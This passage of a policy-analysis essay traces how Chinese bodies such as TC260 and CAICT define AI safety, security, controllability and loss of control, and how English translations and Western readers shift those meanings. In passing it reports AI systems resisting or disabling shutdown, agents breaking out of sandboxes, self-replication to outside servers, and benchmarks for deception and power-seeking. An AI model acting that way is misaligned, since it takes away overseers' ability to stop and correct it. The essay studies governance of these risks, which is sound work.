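TC260 concludes that such behaviour challenges the "operational controllability" (操作可控性) and "interruptibility" (可中断性) of AI. Here "controllable" plainly means that a person can direct and stop a running system, even one that resists being stopped. Earlier texts had left open whether the word meant this. CAICT's 2021 framework had treated the stop button as something engineers could install, but five years later TC260 had to consider that the system might disable it.

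In the preface, TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development through recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to make better AI. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the pace and direction of this development will exceed what humans can foresee and control. In 2024, the first principle included a promise of timely measures against threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights. That promise now also covers threats to human survival and development.

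Much of the 2026 edition is about more immediate dangers. The fifth principle specifically addresses AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions, and a whole annex covers how to manage their risks. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in CCTV's *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), explains that what an agent does online can now affect the physical world. The edition still includes the old supplier problem, in an item on countries that use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off supply.

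### A sentence in Qiushi

The bluntest statement came two months later, in Qing Yuan's (2026) Qiushi essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), dated 16 November 2026. Qing wrote that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival.

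*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. It also records doubts, since some may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and some Chinese readers take the term for "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) more loosely, as a burst of intelligence.

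The warning takes up one sentence in a long essay, after mentions of forged recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing gives more space to inequality, citing World Bank figures that a few developed countries have 87 percent of large models and 91 percent of venture investment in the industry. Qing's proposals are milder than these warnings. In the last part of the essay, which Qiushi's website republished on 27 November, Qing recommends that countries begin with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Qing also asks for red lines, monitoring and emergency response to keep AI always under human control, but rejects a single model of regulation for every country.

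The essay never calls for slower development. Meanwhile, Chinese companies are pursuing the self-improvement that TC260 wants monitored. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu hopes its next model will be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist described recursive self-improvement as "a very plain idea".

Still, the sentence had precedents. TC260 had listed threats to human survival in September, and an expert commentary on the CAC's website had used similar language about Framework 2.0 in 2025. Qing brought the idea into a journal that Party officials read for political guidance.

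### What the two presidents agreed on

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the essay appeared. The next day, Trump told reporters that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. According to Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, they also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI. jacquesthibs notes that the Chinese government published a brief record with few details. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that the Chinese account included a call for both countries to keep AI "always under human control".

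This phrase can cover different promises. In military talks it usually means that a person approves the use of a weapon. The two governments agreed on human control over nuclear weapons in 2024, after their previous round of AI talks, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. A missile system that fires only with an officer's approval would meet that standard, but this would not show whether a company can stop a model that has left its test environment. When the two sides agreed in May 2026 to restart talks, Bessent described a third aim, keeping powerful models away from non-state actors.

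Some Chinese experts had proposed joining these subjects. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wanted the two countries to build on the nuclear agreement and assess cross-border risks such as loss of control over agents. A colleague, Xiao Qian, said one government should care about the other's accidents because it might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. The break-ins that summer made this worry plausible. But the published accounts don't show that the presidents agreed on a way to tell each other about such accidents when they met in Shenzhen.

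### CAICT's lower ranking

The best evidence that alarm did not simply grow is a 58-page report that CAICT published on 24 November 2025, two months after Framework 2.0. CAICT ranked risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. The table is based on the summary in another issue of AI Safety in China.

| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Maturity | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
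| Serious harms that current systems already cause | High | High | Not given | High |
| Data leaks by chatbots in certain industries | Relatively low | High | High | Medium |
| Self-awareness and loss of control linked to AGI | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | Medium-low |
| For example, uses still at the proof-of-concept stage | Not given | Not given | Not given | Low |

Loss of control therefore ranks below a chatbot that leaks data. This ranking is reasonable for deciding what a regulator should fix this year, and CAICT did ask for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. But an immature technology is unlikely to cause harm soon because it is immature, so ranking risks by both likelihood and maturity may count the same fact twice and push distant dangers down the list. The method also gives a regulator little warning if a technology matures quickly.

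The ranking may also be outdated because CAICT was judging AGI, not agents that break out of a sandbox. Its method puts serious harms that current systems already cause at the top, so the incidents of 2026 would move at least some kinds of loss of control up. As far as the published material shows, CAICT has not revised the ranking.

The ranking's four authors worked in or close to government. According to ChinAI, a newsletter of translations, they came from CAICT, the industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. They did list "value alignment lapses" among the unknown risks. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) finds a similar attitude among Chinese policymakers more widely, who largely see AI as powerful but governable.

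CAICT's choice of tests at the time also points towards nearer dangers. With the report, it released results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. Testers without expert knowledge got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. When asked to rewrite code for malicious purposes, the models resisted only 53.7 percent of the time. CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable", the best grade, which means only that the risk is small enough to manage.

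### Tests for deception and loss of control

In February 2026 CAICT gave frontier dangers a formal place in its testing. Its AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, released on 10 February, keeps three older parts, on harmful content, resistance to attacks and safety in use. It adds three new ones, which AI Safety in China lists:

- "Frontier safety" covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields.
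- "Scenario safety" covers particular industries such as energy, finance and transport.
- The last part covers agents and the platforms they run on.

Some of this was a return to earlier work. CAICT's first benchmark, in April 2024, had included "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", as ChinAI points out. CAICT was testing for something like a wish to take control five months before TC260 described it in Framework 1.0. The published update for early 2025 covered only hallucination (stating false things as fact), and all 15 models hallucinated more than 10 percent of the time.

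The first results under the new benchmark cover agents that run on users' own devices, and CAICT anonymises the products, as it usually does. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse an unsafe or malicious task. The results don't show whether an agent would deceive a well-meaning user or resist being switched off, so the gap remains. The tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the benchmark, and CAICT had set no clear date for the rest.

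Others in China do publish such measurements. Concordia AI, which has no power to keep a model off the market, runs its own monitoring platform. Its May 2026 report found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to its *AI Safety in China*.

### What binds anyone?

By December 2026 the demand for human control appears in texts of very different force.

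| Text | What it asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | AI always under human control | Guides officials; sets no duty for a company |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Prevention of loss of control, especially by agents | Voluntary |
| Guidelines on agents, May 2026 | Ways to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour; users keep the final decision | Joint guidance from the CAC and other bodies |
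| Ethics review measures, March 2026 | Users can control, guide and intervene in a system's basic operations | Binding on organisations that must hold reviews |
| Revised Cybersecurity Law | General support for AI safety and development | Law, but with no new duties for developers |

Only the ethics measures require a project to show controllability before it goes ahead. The guidelines on agents address the danger more directly by naming "operational loss of control" as a security risk.

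No law obliges companies to follow Framework 3.0, but ignoring it could still harm them. Wen Yuheng calls it a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company. The framework can also become standards. TC260 published a plan for standards four months after Framework 1.0, and ten days after Framework 2.0 it invited organisations to help draft a standard on grading risks. In March 2026 it set up a separate working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who asked members to anticipate frontier risks. The group discussed 16 proposed national standards that May, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). TC260's stated priorities for the year included agents and safety guardrails, but no separate standard on loss of control.

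Wang Zhiwei, who works at a CAC technical centre, said after the release of Framework 3.0 that China still lacked regular professional testing of safety guardrails, contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Emergency planning has a similar gap. TC260's September 2025 guide to AI incidents grades them and sets out responses but does not explicitly address frontier risks, as *AI Safety in China #23* observed.

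A national AI law could change this. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences argued in late 2025 that the State Council should have the legal power to suspend the development or use of AI that threatens human existence, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Zhou's institute has since outlined a model law that would require developers of foundation models to monitor and prevent catastrophes caused by technical loss of control. Both are scholars' proposals. Under Zhou's, the central government would have final control and could stop a project that its developers still considered safe.

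The government has moved more slowly. The State Council first announced plans for an AI law in 2023, but its later legislative plans were vaguer. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was accelerating research into broader legislation. On 3 November the state planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, as the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). The announcement creates no legal duties, and a company that lost control of a model in December 2026 would still answer under laws written for hacking, data leaks and forbidden content.

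## What changes when the terms are put into English?

In October 2018 Xi told the Politburo to ensure that AI is anquan, kekao and kekong. Within three years, the clause had four English versions. Xinhua translated anquan as "safe" in an English report reprinted in DBW's *Xi stresses boosting healthy development of new-generation AI* (2018). Four days later, DigiChina translated the longer Chinese report and used "secure". CSET translated the clause two different ways, in the prefaces of China Electronics Standardization Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019) and the 2021 white paper by CAICT and JD Explore Academy.

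| English version | Who used it | What a reader would probably infer |
|---|---|---|
| "safe, reliable and controllable" | Xinhua, 2018 | AI should not cause accidents, and people should be able to direct it |
| "secure, reliable, and controllable" | DigiChina, 2018 | AI should withstand hackers and hostile states |
| "security, reliability, and control" | CSET, 2020 | Somebody, probably the government, should control AI |
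| "security, reliability, and controllability" | CSET, 2021 | AI should have certain technical properties, including protection from attack |
| "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable" | DigiChina, 2019, in the Governance Principles | The Chinese word has two senses and the translator did not choose |

"Control" is the furthest from the Chinese. Kekong is an adjective describing AI, while "ensure the control of AI" describes something people do to it. Because Xi leads the Communist Party, most readers will assume that the Party does the controlling. He may have meant that, but he named nobody in the clause. When Party leaders repeated the formula in 2023, PBS's *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* gave it as "safety, reliability and ability to control AI", which also implies that somebody does the controlling.

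Translating anquan as "safe" has a different drawback. Just before the formula, Xi asked officials to safeguard national security (guojia anquan), so a Chinese reader sees anquan twice in a row. An English reader sees that repetition only if the second anquan is also translated as "security".

CSET later switched from "security" to "safety", translating the phrase in Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) as "safety, reliability, and controllability". The three Chinese adjectives were the same as in the white paper CSET translated in 2020. Because Ben Murphy edited both translations, a careful reader might wrongly conclude that Chinese leaders had moved from security to safety. The 2020 translator had explained that "security" suited most of the white paper and was the default in doubtful cases. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2025 session,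 the editor, Graham Webster, noted that translations of the Chinese word for both "safety" and "security" are "rarely perfect" and vary by context.

Xinhua's English report also left out part of the 2018 speech. In the Chinese report, Xi called for AI in "social governance" and public security, a field that includes policing, shortly before he turned to risk. The English report goes from old-age care and housekeeping straight to risk. The omission may not have been deliberate, since a short report has to leave something out, but it makes "safe" easier to read as a purely technical aim.

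### Safety, security or both?

Sheehan uses "safety/security" where anquan is ambiguous, and Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) does the same. The convention makes the ambiguity visible, but it can suggest that the author meant both. It is also hard to apply consistently. In the Governance Principles, DigiChina translates anquan as "safe/secure" in the preamble, "secure/safe" and "safety/security" in principle five, and then plain "security" for the ability to assess AI.

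Context sometimes shows what a term means. In the Central Committee's Third Plenum decision of 2024, the call for AI oversight comes after food and drug safety and biological threats, and immediately after cybersecurity. Content produced by generative AI appears in a separate section. Sheehan concluded from this placement that the call concerned large-scale threats to the public, not political content.

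Translations can differ in how much government action they imply. In the official English, the Party wants to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates this more directly as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." Both use "safety", but "regulation" suggests binding rules, while "oversight" might mean only that officials keep watch.

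Translators who distinguish safety from security don't always draw the line in the same place. Concordia AI counts accidents and misuse as safety problems and reserves "security" for attacks on the AI system itself. In CSET's notes on the generative AI standard, safety means preventing accidents and unforeseen problems, while security means preventing deliberate abuse or sabotage. Using a chatbot to help design a poison would therefore be a safety problem under Concordia AI's definition and a security problem under CSET's.

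Political content fits neither definition well. A chatbot that accurately describes a banned protest has not had an accident, and nobody has sabotaged it. CSET nevertheless calls the standard "Basic Safety Requirements", reasoning that the drafters mainly discuss accidents and unforeseen problems. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025), an overview of this group of standards, however, describes them as reflecting the leadership's concern about content that the Party finds objectionable. Someone who reads only the standard's English title could miss this political concern.

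CSET also needed both "safety" and "security" to translate the standard itself, issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China. In the translation, a model that runs on a phone must have a "security module", which uses a keyword library to conduct "safety reviews" of what the model writes. The introduction calls a companion standard for training data "Security Specifications", but CSET had translated the draft of that standard as Standardization Administration of China's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024). An English reader could easily take these for two different standards.

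### Does official English prefer "safety"?

The evidence is mixed on whether Chinese officials choose the word "safety" whenever they write for foreigners so that their policies sound like other governments' AI safety work.

TC260 supplied its own English text of Framework 1.0, which appears in *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2025) from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. SESEC's *Landscape of AI Security Standards in China* (2025) calls the same document the "Artificial Intelligence Security Governance Framework". For the announcement of Framework 2.0, the table includes *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025), from the official newspapers China Daily and Science and Technology Daily.

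| Text | Official or state-media English | Independent English |
|---|---|---|
| Governance Principles, principle five | "Safety and Controllability" | DigiChina: "Secure/safe and controllable" |
| Framework 1.0, title | "AI Safety Governance Framework" | SESEC: "Artificial Intelligence Security Governance Framework" |
| Generative AI standard, title | "Basic security requirements" | CSET: "Basic Safety Requirements" |
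| Announcement of Framework 2.0 | China Daily: "AI safety, ethics and governance"; Science and Technology Daily: "AI security, ethics, and regulation" | Geopolitechs: "AI safety, ethics, and governance" |

The first two rows support the suspicion. TC260 wrote in the introduction to Framework 1.0 that it wanted to promote consensus among governments and international organisations, many of which were already discussing "AI safety". But in the first principle of the same English text, TC260 calls for "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security", a stock phrase of Chinese diplomacy.

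The generative AI standard is a counterexample, since its Chinese drafters chose "security" and the American translators chose "safety". State media are also inconsistent. In June 2019, according to TechNode (2019), Xinhua called principle five "security and controllability", although the expert committee's English text used "safety". China Daily used "safety" for the announcement of Framework 2.0, then wrote of "AI security risks" in an article on the framework two months later.

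Official English documents written mainly for foreign governments may tend to use "safety", but there are too few examples to establish a rule. The differences between newspapers seem more likely to come from separate translators than from a coordinated effort.

### Trusted, trustworthy or credible?

Kexin is a smaller problem to translate. Reuters translated the new principle in Framework 2.0 as "trusted application", while Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) has "trustworthy application". A system is trusted if people rely on it, whether or not they should, and trustworthy if they have good reason to. In computer security, "trusted" describes the parts of a system that the rest depends on. "Credible", another dictionary translation, suits a witness or a promise better than a machine.

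Sentence structure can change the meaning even when translators agree on the word. In the official English version of the Governance Principles by the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence, developers improve transparency, reliability and controllability "to make the systems more traceable, trustworthy, and easier to audit and monitor". This makes controllability a means of earning trust. DigiChina's translation presents trustworthiness as a further goal that developers should "gradually achieve", which is closer to the Chinese. A company reading the official version might think it had earned trust by improving its controls.

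Even a perfect translation would leave the English word vague. Probasco, Toney and Curlee (2023), in *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI*, compared how American policymakers and AI researchers use the same vocabulary. They searched about 2.3 million AI papers from 2010 to 2021 for 13 keywords, mostly from a risk framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). About 14 percent of the papers contained at least one keyword in the title or abstract. For each keyword, they then read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers from 2021.

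More than half of the papers on "reliability" used the word as NIST does, for a system's ability to perform without failure. About a third were about using AI to make something else more reliable, such as a tunnel-boring machine. For "safety" and "security", roughly half were about using AI to protect something else. This confusion doesn't come only from translation, since CAICT also mixed the security of AI with the use of AI for security in 2018, when it counted censorship software as part of AI security. The count covers the most cited papers, which may not be typical.

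Probasco and colleagues call trustworthy AI a concept that is "hard to bound". In a glossary published by Brookings (2024), American experts similarly wrote that a meaningful and testable definition of trustworthiness "remains a work in progress". They also knew of no method for measuring how much users trust an AI system.

### Controllable by whom?

English translations of kekong can add a controller that the Chinese leaves out, as "control" does in Xi's formula. The intended controller can also change within a single document. In the passages of Framework 2.0 that CISS quotes, TC260 wants AI to remain "under human control", where the controller is humanity. It also wants safety guardrails to ensure the "controllability, compliance, and safety of generated content", where the company controls what its chatbot writes, following rules set by the state. The ethics review measures of 2026 put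 users in control. "Controllable" is a correct translation in all these cases, but an English reader has to work out each time who is meant to be in control.

The English word "control" may also translate a term other than kekong. In principle five, the official translators wrote that AI "control capacities" should improve, while DigiChina used "management capabilities". The Chinese term is guankong (管控), which combines managing with controlling and is a common word for what authorities do.

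The change to shikong is more serious. In the Chinese text of Framework 2.0, TC260 promises to guard against shikong fengxian (失控风险), "risks of loss of control", that threaten human survival. The English text quoted by CISS uses "uncontrolled risks". This could mean any danger that nobody has managed properly, such as an epidemic, so the English loses the idea of AI escaping human control in one of the sentences where it matters most.

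Zizhu kekong is the easiest term to misread. In 2025 Xi called for AI chips and basic software that are zizhu kekong. CSET translated this as "autonomously controllable", and Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* as "self-controlled". In an article about AI, either translation could suggest a machine that controls itself, which is nearly the opposite of human control. Lingua Sinica explains that Xi was asking for independence from foreign suppliers. DigiChina generally uses "independent" or "indigenous", and Webster adds that the term means freedom from "problematic foreign dependencies or interference". These versions are less literal but much less likely to mislead readers who don't know the phrase's history.

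### A "cautious approach" to AGI?

A summary can change the meaning more than the translation of any single word. CSET's web page for the 2021 white paper opens with a short abstract, which reports that CAICT and JD recommended "a cautious approach" to research on artificial general intelligence. The translated preface and a link to the full text follow.

"Cautious" fits the request for early work on safety but leaves out the encouragement to explore paths to AGI. A reader who read only the abstract might think a government think tank wanted to slow down AGI research.

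The abstract also changes the purpose of federated learning and differential privacy. According to CSET, the white paper recommends them to help AI systems "withstand cyberattacks". The white paper itself treats them as data protection techniques, and neither is mainly a defence against someone breaking into a system. Both changes probably result from compressing a long paper into a few sentences, but many readers will read only the abstract.

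### Parallel glossaries

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua's CISS began an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security in 2019. The participants found that they needed to know exactly what the other side meant, so American experts wrote one glossary and Chinese experts another. They chose this over a single agreed dictionary so that readers could see where the definitions differed.

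Both sides published their first results in August 2024. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, they proposed 20 terms related to AI risk and exchanged definitions of nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Brookings added nine terms in March 2025 and one more on 20 January 2026. The last was probably "loss of control", since the Chinese entry on that term is dated 28 December 2025.

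Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, wrote the Chinese entry. Li found no established definition of shikong for AI in Chinese literature, although TC260 had made preventing it a principle three months earlier. General definitions treated shikong as the opposite of control. Li therefore started from a dictionary and a book on military command and added the scenario in Framework 2.0. Under the definition Li proposed, control is lost if an AI system fails to operate according to the goals humans intended, or if humans cannot effectively supervise it and intervene.

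In the American definition, loss of control is a situation in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system. The American experts name possible causes, including misalignment, deception, self-improvement and self-replication. The table applies both definitions to invented cases.

| Case | Chinese definition | American definition |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's model refuses sound businesses, but staff can switch it off | Loss of control | Not loss of control |
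| A model copies itself to an outside server and nobody can stop it | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| A network fault cuts operators off from an AI that is working as planned | Loss of control | Probably loss of control |
| Someone uses a chatbot to learn how to make a nerve agent | Unclear, but the entry lists a similar case | Not loss of control |

The Chinese definition is broader because, read literally, it includes ordinary malfunctions that people can still correct. A Chinese official who reported a case of shikong might therefore alarm American counterparts more than intended.

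The nerve agent case comes from a passage in Framework 2.0 that Li lists as a type of shikong. The passage warns that terrorists could obtain knowledge about weapons if nobody manages the model properly. The knowledge escapes control, but the AI may be doing exactly what its user asks. English-speaking researchers would normally call this misuse. The English edition makes the passage harder to follow by mistakenly saying "without insufficient management" where the Chinese means "without effective management".

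The glossaries also define "controllability" differently. CISS's 2024 definition includes the ability to interrupt an AI system and shut it down. Brookings defines controllability as the ability to understand, regulate and manage a system's decisions and output, and covers switching it off under a separate term, "governability". If a Chinese negotiator asked for kekong and the interpreter said "controllability", an American using the Brookings glossary could agree without committing to a way to shut the system down.

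Li suggested that two tests from international law, which lawyers use to decide how far a state controls an armed group, might help to measure control over AI. A state has "overall control" if it supports the group and also organises, coordinates or plans its military actions. It has "effective control" only if it directly ordered the particular act. By analogy, a company that trains an AI agent and plans its work might have overall control of it. But if the agent takes a thousand small steps and nobody ordered the one that caused harm, the company would not have had effective control of that step. The stricter test would leave most of an agent's actions outside human control even when the agent worked well, so it may be better suited to assigning blame after an accident than to judging whether a system is safe to use.

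Neither glossary binds a government. The American experts call their definitions interim and accept that official policy will replace them. They chose terms for military and security talks, so they defined autonomous weapons and escalation but included no entries for "safety" or "security".

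## How did Western readers interpret the vocabulary?

In 2015 foreign companies saw "secure and controllable" as a cover for protecting Chinese industry. Readers began debating ethics in 2019, when Chinese institutes started publishing AI principles in English. Some thought the institutes mainly wanted to improve China's image. Others thought the institutes had borrowed from an international list, or were using familiar words for different values. By 2025 the main dispute was over "AI safety". Some Western researchers took the term as a sign that China shared their fear of catastrophe, while others took it as a euphemism for political control.

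### "Hard to take them seriously"

The Beijing AI Principles surprised journalists in May 2019 because they called for respect for privacy and freedom in a country known for watching its citizens. MIT Technology Review found them "remarkably similar" to Western frameworks and thought they might show that the government was willing to rethink its use of AI, according to an excerpt published by EISMD. The international law firm CMS warned in *Why does Beijing suddenly care about AI ethics?* (2019) that readers could easily dismiss the talk of privacy as disingenuous, but it was encouraged that Chinese policy circles seemed willing to discuss such things openly.

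TechNode, an English-language site on Chinese technology, gave the sceptics their best evidence. Researchers with Chinese state funding had published a paper in 2018 on AI models that could identify a person's ethnicity. The government programmes Skynet and Sharp Eyes monitored people inside China. Alibaba, which belonged to the industry league that endorsed the principles, had just brought its smart-city system to Shanghai, with 1,100 facial recognition cameras.

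Yet TechNode thought the drafters had probably written in good faith. Both judgements can be true, because the scientists who wrote the principles did not control the police. Some readers may have missed this because "Beijing" is also shorthand for the Chinese government. In an online forum, one commenter on Xinhua's report had to explain that here it meant a group of institutes and companies, most of them based in the city. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a study by the Berlin think tank MERICS, describes "a web of public and private players, interests and voices" behind Chinese initiatives of this kind.

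But the science ministry backed BAAI and, in TechNode's view, very likely approved the text. Hannover Messe's *China develops ethical guidelines for AI use*, a trade-fair news item, reports that the ministry and the city commissioned the principles. It also notes that they are general enough for people to interpret in quite different ways.

A reviewer for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute also found it "quite surprising, to say the least" that the Ethical Norms of 2021 appeared when, in the reviewer's view, China's human rights record had become even worse.

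Chinese writers were just as suspicious of American principles. In October 2019, a board advising the Pentagon published principles for military AI. CSET's *Chinese Reaction to Fall 2019 U.S. AI-Related Initiatives* records that Chinese commentators called the principles "false ethics" because the board had not renounced lethal weapons that use AI. In both cases, the critics compared a text with the worst practice of the country it came from.

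That comparison can show that a principle has failed to restrain a government, but it shows little about why anyone wrote it. A better test of sincerity is whether the people who wrote it, or their government, later accept some burden. The ethics review rules of 2026 impose some burden, which the 2019 principles did not.

### A list from abroad

Sheehan argued in MacroPolo in 2021 that the similarity that surprised journalists arose because Chinese authors had read the foreign texts. Sheehan had compared the white paper by CAICT and JD Explore Academy with other frameworks. The white paper's definition of trustworthy AI resembles both Deloitte's list and the OECD's definition. It also surveys foreign work, including White House executive orders, European regulation and projects at IBM and the Linux Foundation.

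Chinese writers outside government also cited foreign sources. *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* recorded the foreign sources cited in writing about AI ethics on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and publishing app. About 30 percent of the writers cited American sources, 8 percent European ones and 29 percent both. Some academics discussed at length how Chinese schools and hospitals might apply the EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI, but the most frequently cited set of principles was Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which come from science fiction. These citations are better evidence of what the writers had read than of what they intended to do.

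*AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* finds a similar overlap in three government-backed texts: the Beijing AI Principles, the Governance Principles and the industry alliance's Joint Pledge. All three include the five principles that ethics documents around the world converge on. They add two more, one on diversity and inclusivity and one on openness and sharing, which encourage cooperation across disciplines and borders.

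Sheehan saw an opportunity in this borrowing. American criticism of China's use of AI often gets little attention there, but Chinese experts follow foreign debates about surveillance and privacy and may adopt some of the ideas. Sheehan did not expect this to stop the worst abuses. Once a Chinese document borrows a word, what the word requires depends on the officials, courts and companies that use it.

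### Similar principles, different results

Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, compare the eight Governance Principles with the EU's requirements for trustworthy AI. They argue that principles that look similar can have different meanings, and they distrust the consensus that such lists seem to show.

In *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence*, Roberts, Cowls and colleagues (2020) accept that Chinese principles resemble those of Europe and North America, but expect significantly different results because China's institutions and culture are different. They think Chinese principles might give more weight to social responsibility and less to individual rights.

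Roberts and colleagues' best example is privacy, which all the Chinese principles they examined set out to protect. In 2018 China issued a detailed standard on personal information, and Baidu and the payment service Alipay had to change their data policies because they had not followed its spirit. But the standard had wide exceptions, including one for "significant public interests". EU law has a similar exception, but independent courts police it. Roberts and colleagues conclude that the Chinese policy protected people more as consumers than as citizens. The 2021 privacy law kept that division, so their prediction has held up fairly well.

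They also describe a health scheme in which WeDoctor, a company backed by Tencent, worked with local governments to give villagers free check-ups. The company automatically uploaded the results and used them to train its AI products without asking each patient for consent. An official could call this people-centered because the AI helped village doctors with diagnoses in a country with 1.8 doctors per 1,000 people, about half the OECD average. A European regulator could object that a people-centered scheme would have asked patients for consent.

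Institutions explain more of this than culture does. Many Chinese people evidently wanted more privacy than they had. When Baidu's co-founder Robin Li said in 2018 that Chinese people were often willing to trade privacy for convenience, social media users reacted angrily. In one survey that Roberts and colleagues cite, 54 percent of respondents called leaks of personal data a severe problem.

*Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) argues that people often mistake misunderstandings for conflicts of values. Zeng Yi, the lead drafter of the Beijing AI Principles, co-wrote it, so it isn't a purely outside view. One of its examples is China's "social credit" system, which Western commentators often described as a single score for all 1.4 billion citizens when it was a collection of separate schemes, many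 aimed at fraud or local corruption. The paper also reports that Chinese readers tend to treat the United States as the whole West and overlook Europe's different approach to privacy.

They expect deep disagreements about the individual and the state to remain even with better translation, but they propose that governments can agree on a practice for different reasons. An American official may want a shutdown switch to protect the public from a rogue system, and a Chinese official may want one to protect the Party as well as the public. The two officials could still agree on how to test the switch.

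The paper attributes to the philosopher Wong the objection that norms everyone can agree on may become too thin to require anything. It replies that a norm supported by several moral traditions should be harder to abandon. This reply works when people can test whether a norm is met, for example by checking whether a machine stops. "People-centered" is a harder case, because two governments can both accept the phrase and still disagree about whether the villagers should have given consent.

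### Does China fear the same catastrophe?

Sheehan wrote in August 2024 that there was "mounting evidence" that Chinese scientists and officials shared Western concerns about extreme risks. The evidence depends more on who was speaking than on official slogans. Gao Wen, who had lectured the Politburo on AI, co-wrote a paper in 2021 on an AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. He and his co-authors warned that without enough countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". In October 2023 Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in a paper that named human extinction as a possible result of unchecked AI. Another co-author was Xue Lan, who chaired the expert committee behind the 2021 Ethical Norms.

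Chinese academics often advise the government directly and have more influence on policy than American academics do. A few days after the Third Plenum decision of July 2024 became public, an official explainer mentioned AI's risks to employment and privacy but not catastrophic ones. A later article in the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, was closer to the scientists' concerns and called for research into "frontier safety technology" for large models.

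Sheehan acknowledged limits to the evidence. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks in November 2023, for example, but the declaration imposed no new duties, and Chinese officials had another reason to sign, since they feared being shut out of international rule-making. Sheehan also noted that leading Chinese AI companies published relatively little safety research.

MIRI, an American research institute that warns of extinction from advanced AI, collected later statements in its July 2026 memo as evidence that China wants to coordinate. The most important is from Xi's speech that month, in which he called for constantly refining "measures to forestall loss of control". That wording makes it harder to argue that Xi meant only national security when he asked for controllable AI. The memo also quotes China's UN ambassador, who in 2023 compared AI to a "runaway wild horse"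 and wanted humans to be able to press a stop button at critical moments.

As the memo's title, "Promising Signals", suggests, MIRI chose statements that support cooperation and didn't weigh them against rules, budgets or contrary statements. Many of the speakers were addressing international audiences. Their statements are good evidence that Chinese leaders are willing to talk about loss of control, but weaker evidence that they will make sacrifices to prevent it.

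Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, argued in a 2025 newsletter that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." His evidence included tests, published in July 2025 by the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, of how far Chinese and foreign models posed severe risks. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Clark noted that both the risks tested and the methods used had moved closer to those in Britain and America. The laboratory also used testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Shared tests are better evidence of agreement than shared vocabulary, because another laboratory can repeat them and compare the results.

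Alex Colville of China Media Project quoted Clark's sentence that summer to disagree with it. Colville supported talks between scientists about catastrophic risks but objected to the idea of convergence. He argued that the Party's political goals limit what Chinese companies and scientists can do, whatever they personally believe, and that parts of what the Chinese state calls safe are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. Colville considered the content standard for chatbots better evidence of the official meaning of "AI safety" than anything Chinese delegates said abroad.

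### What 17 companies promised

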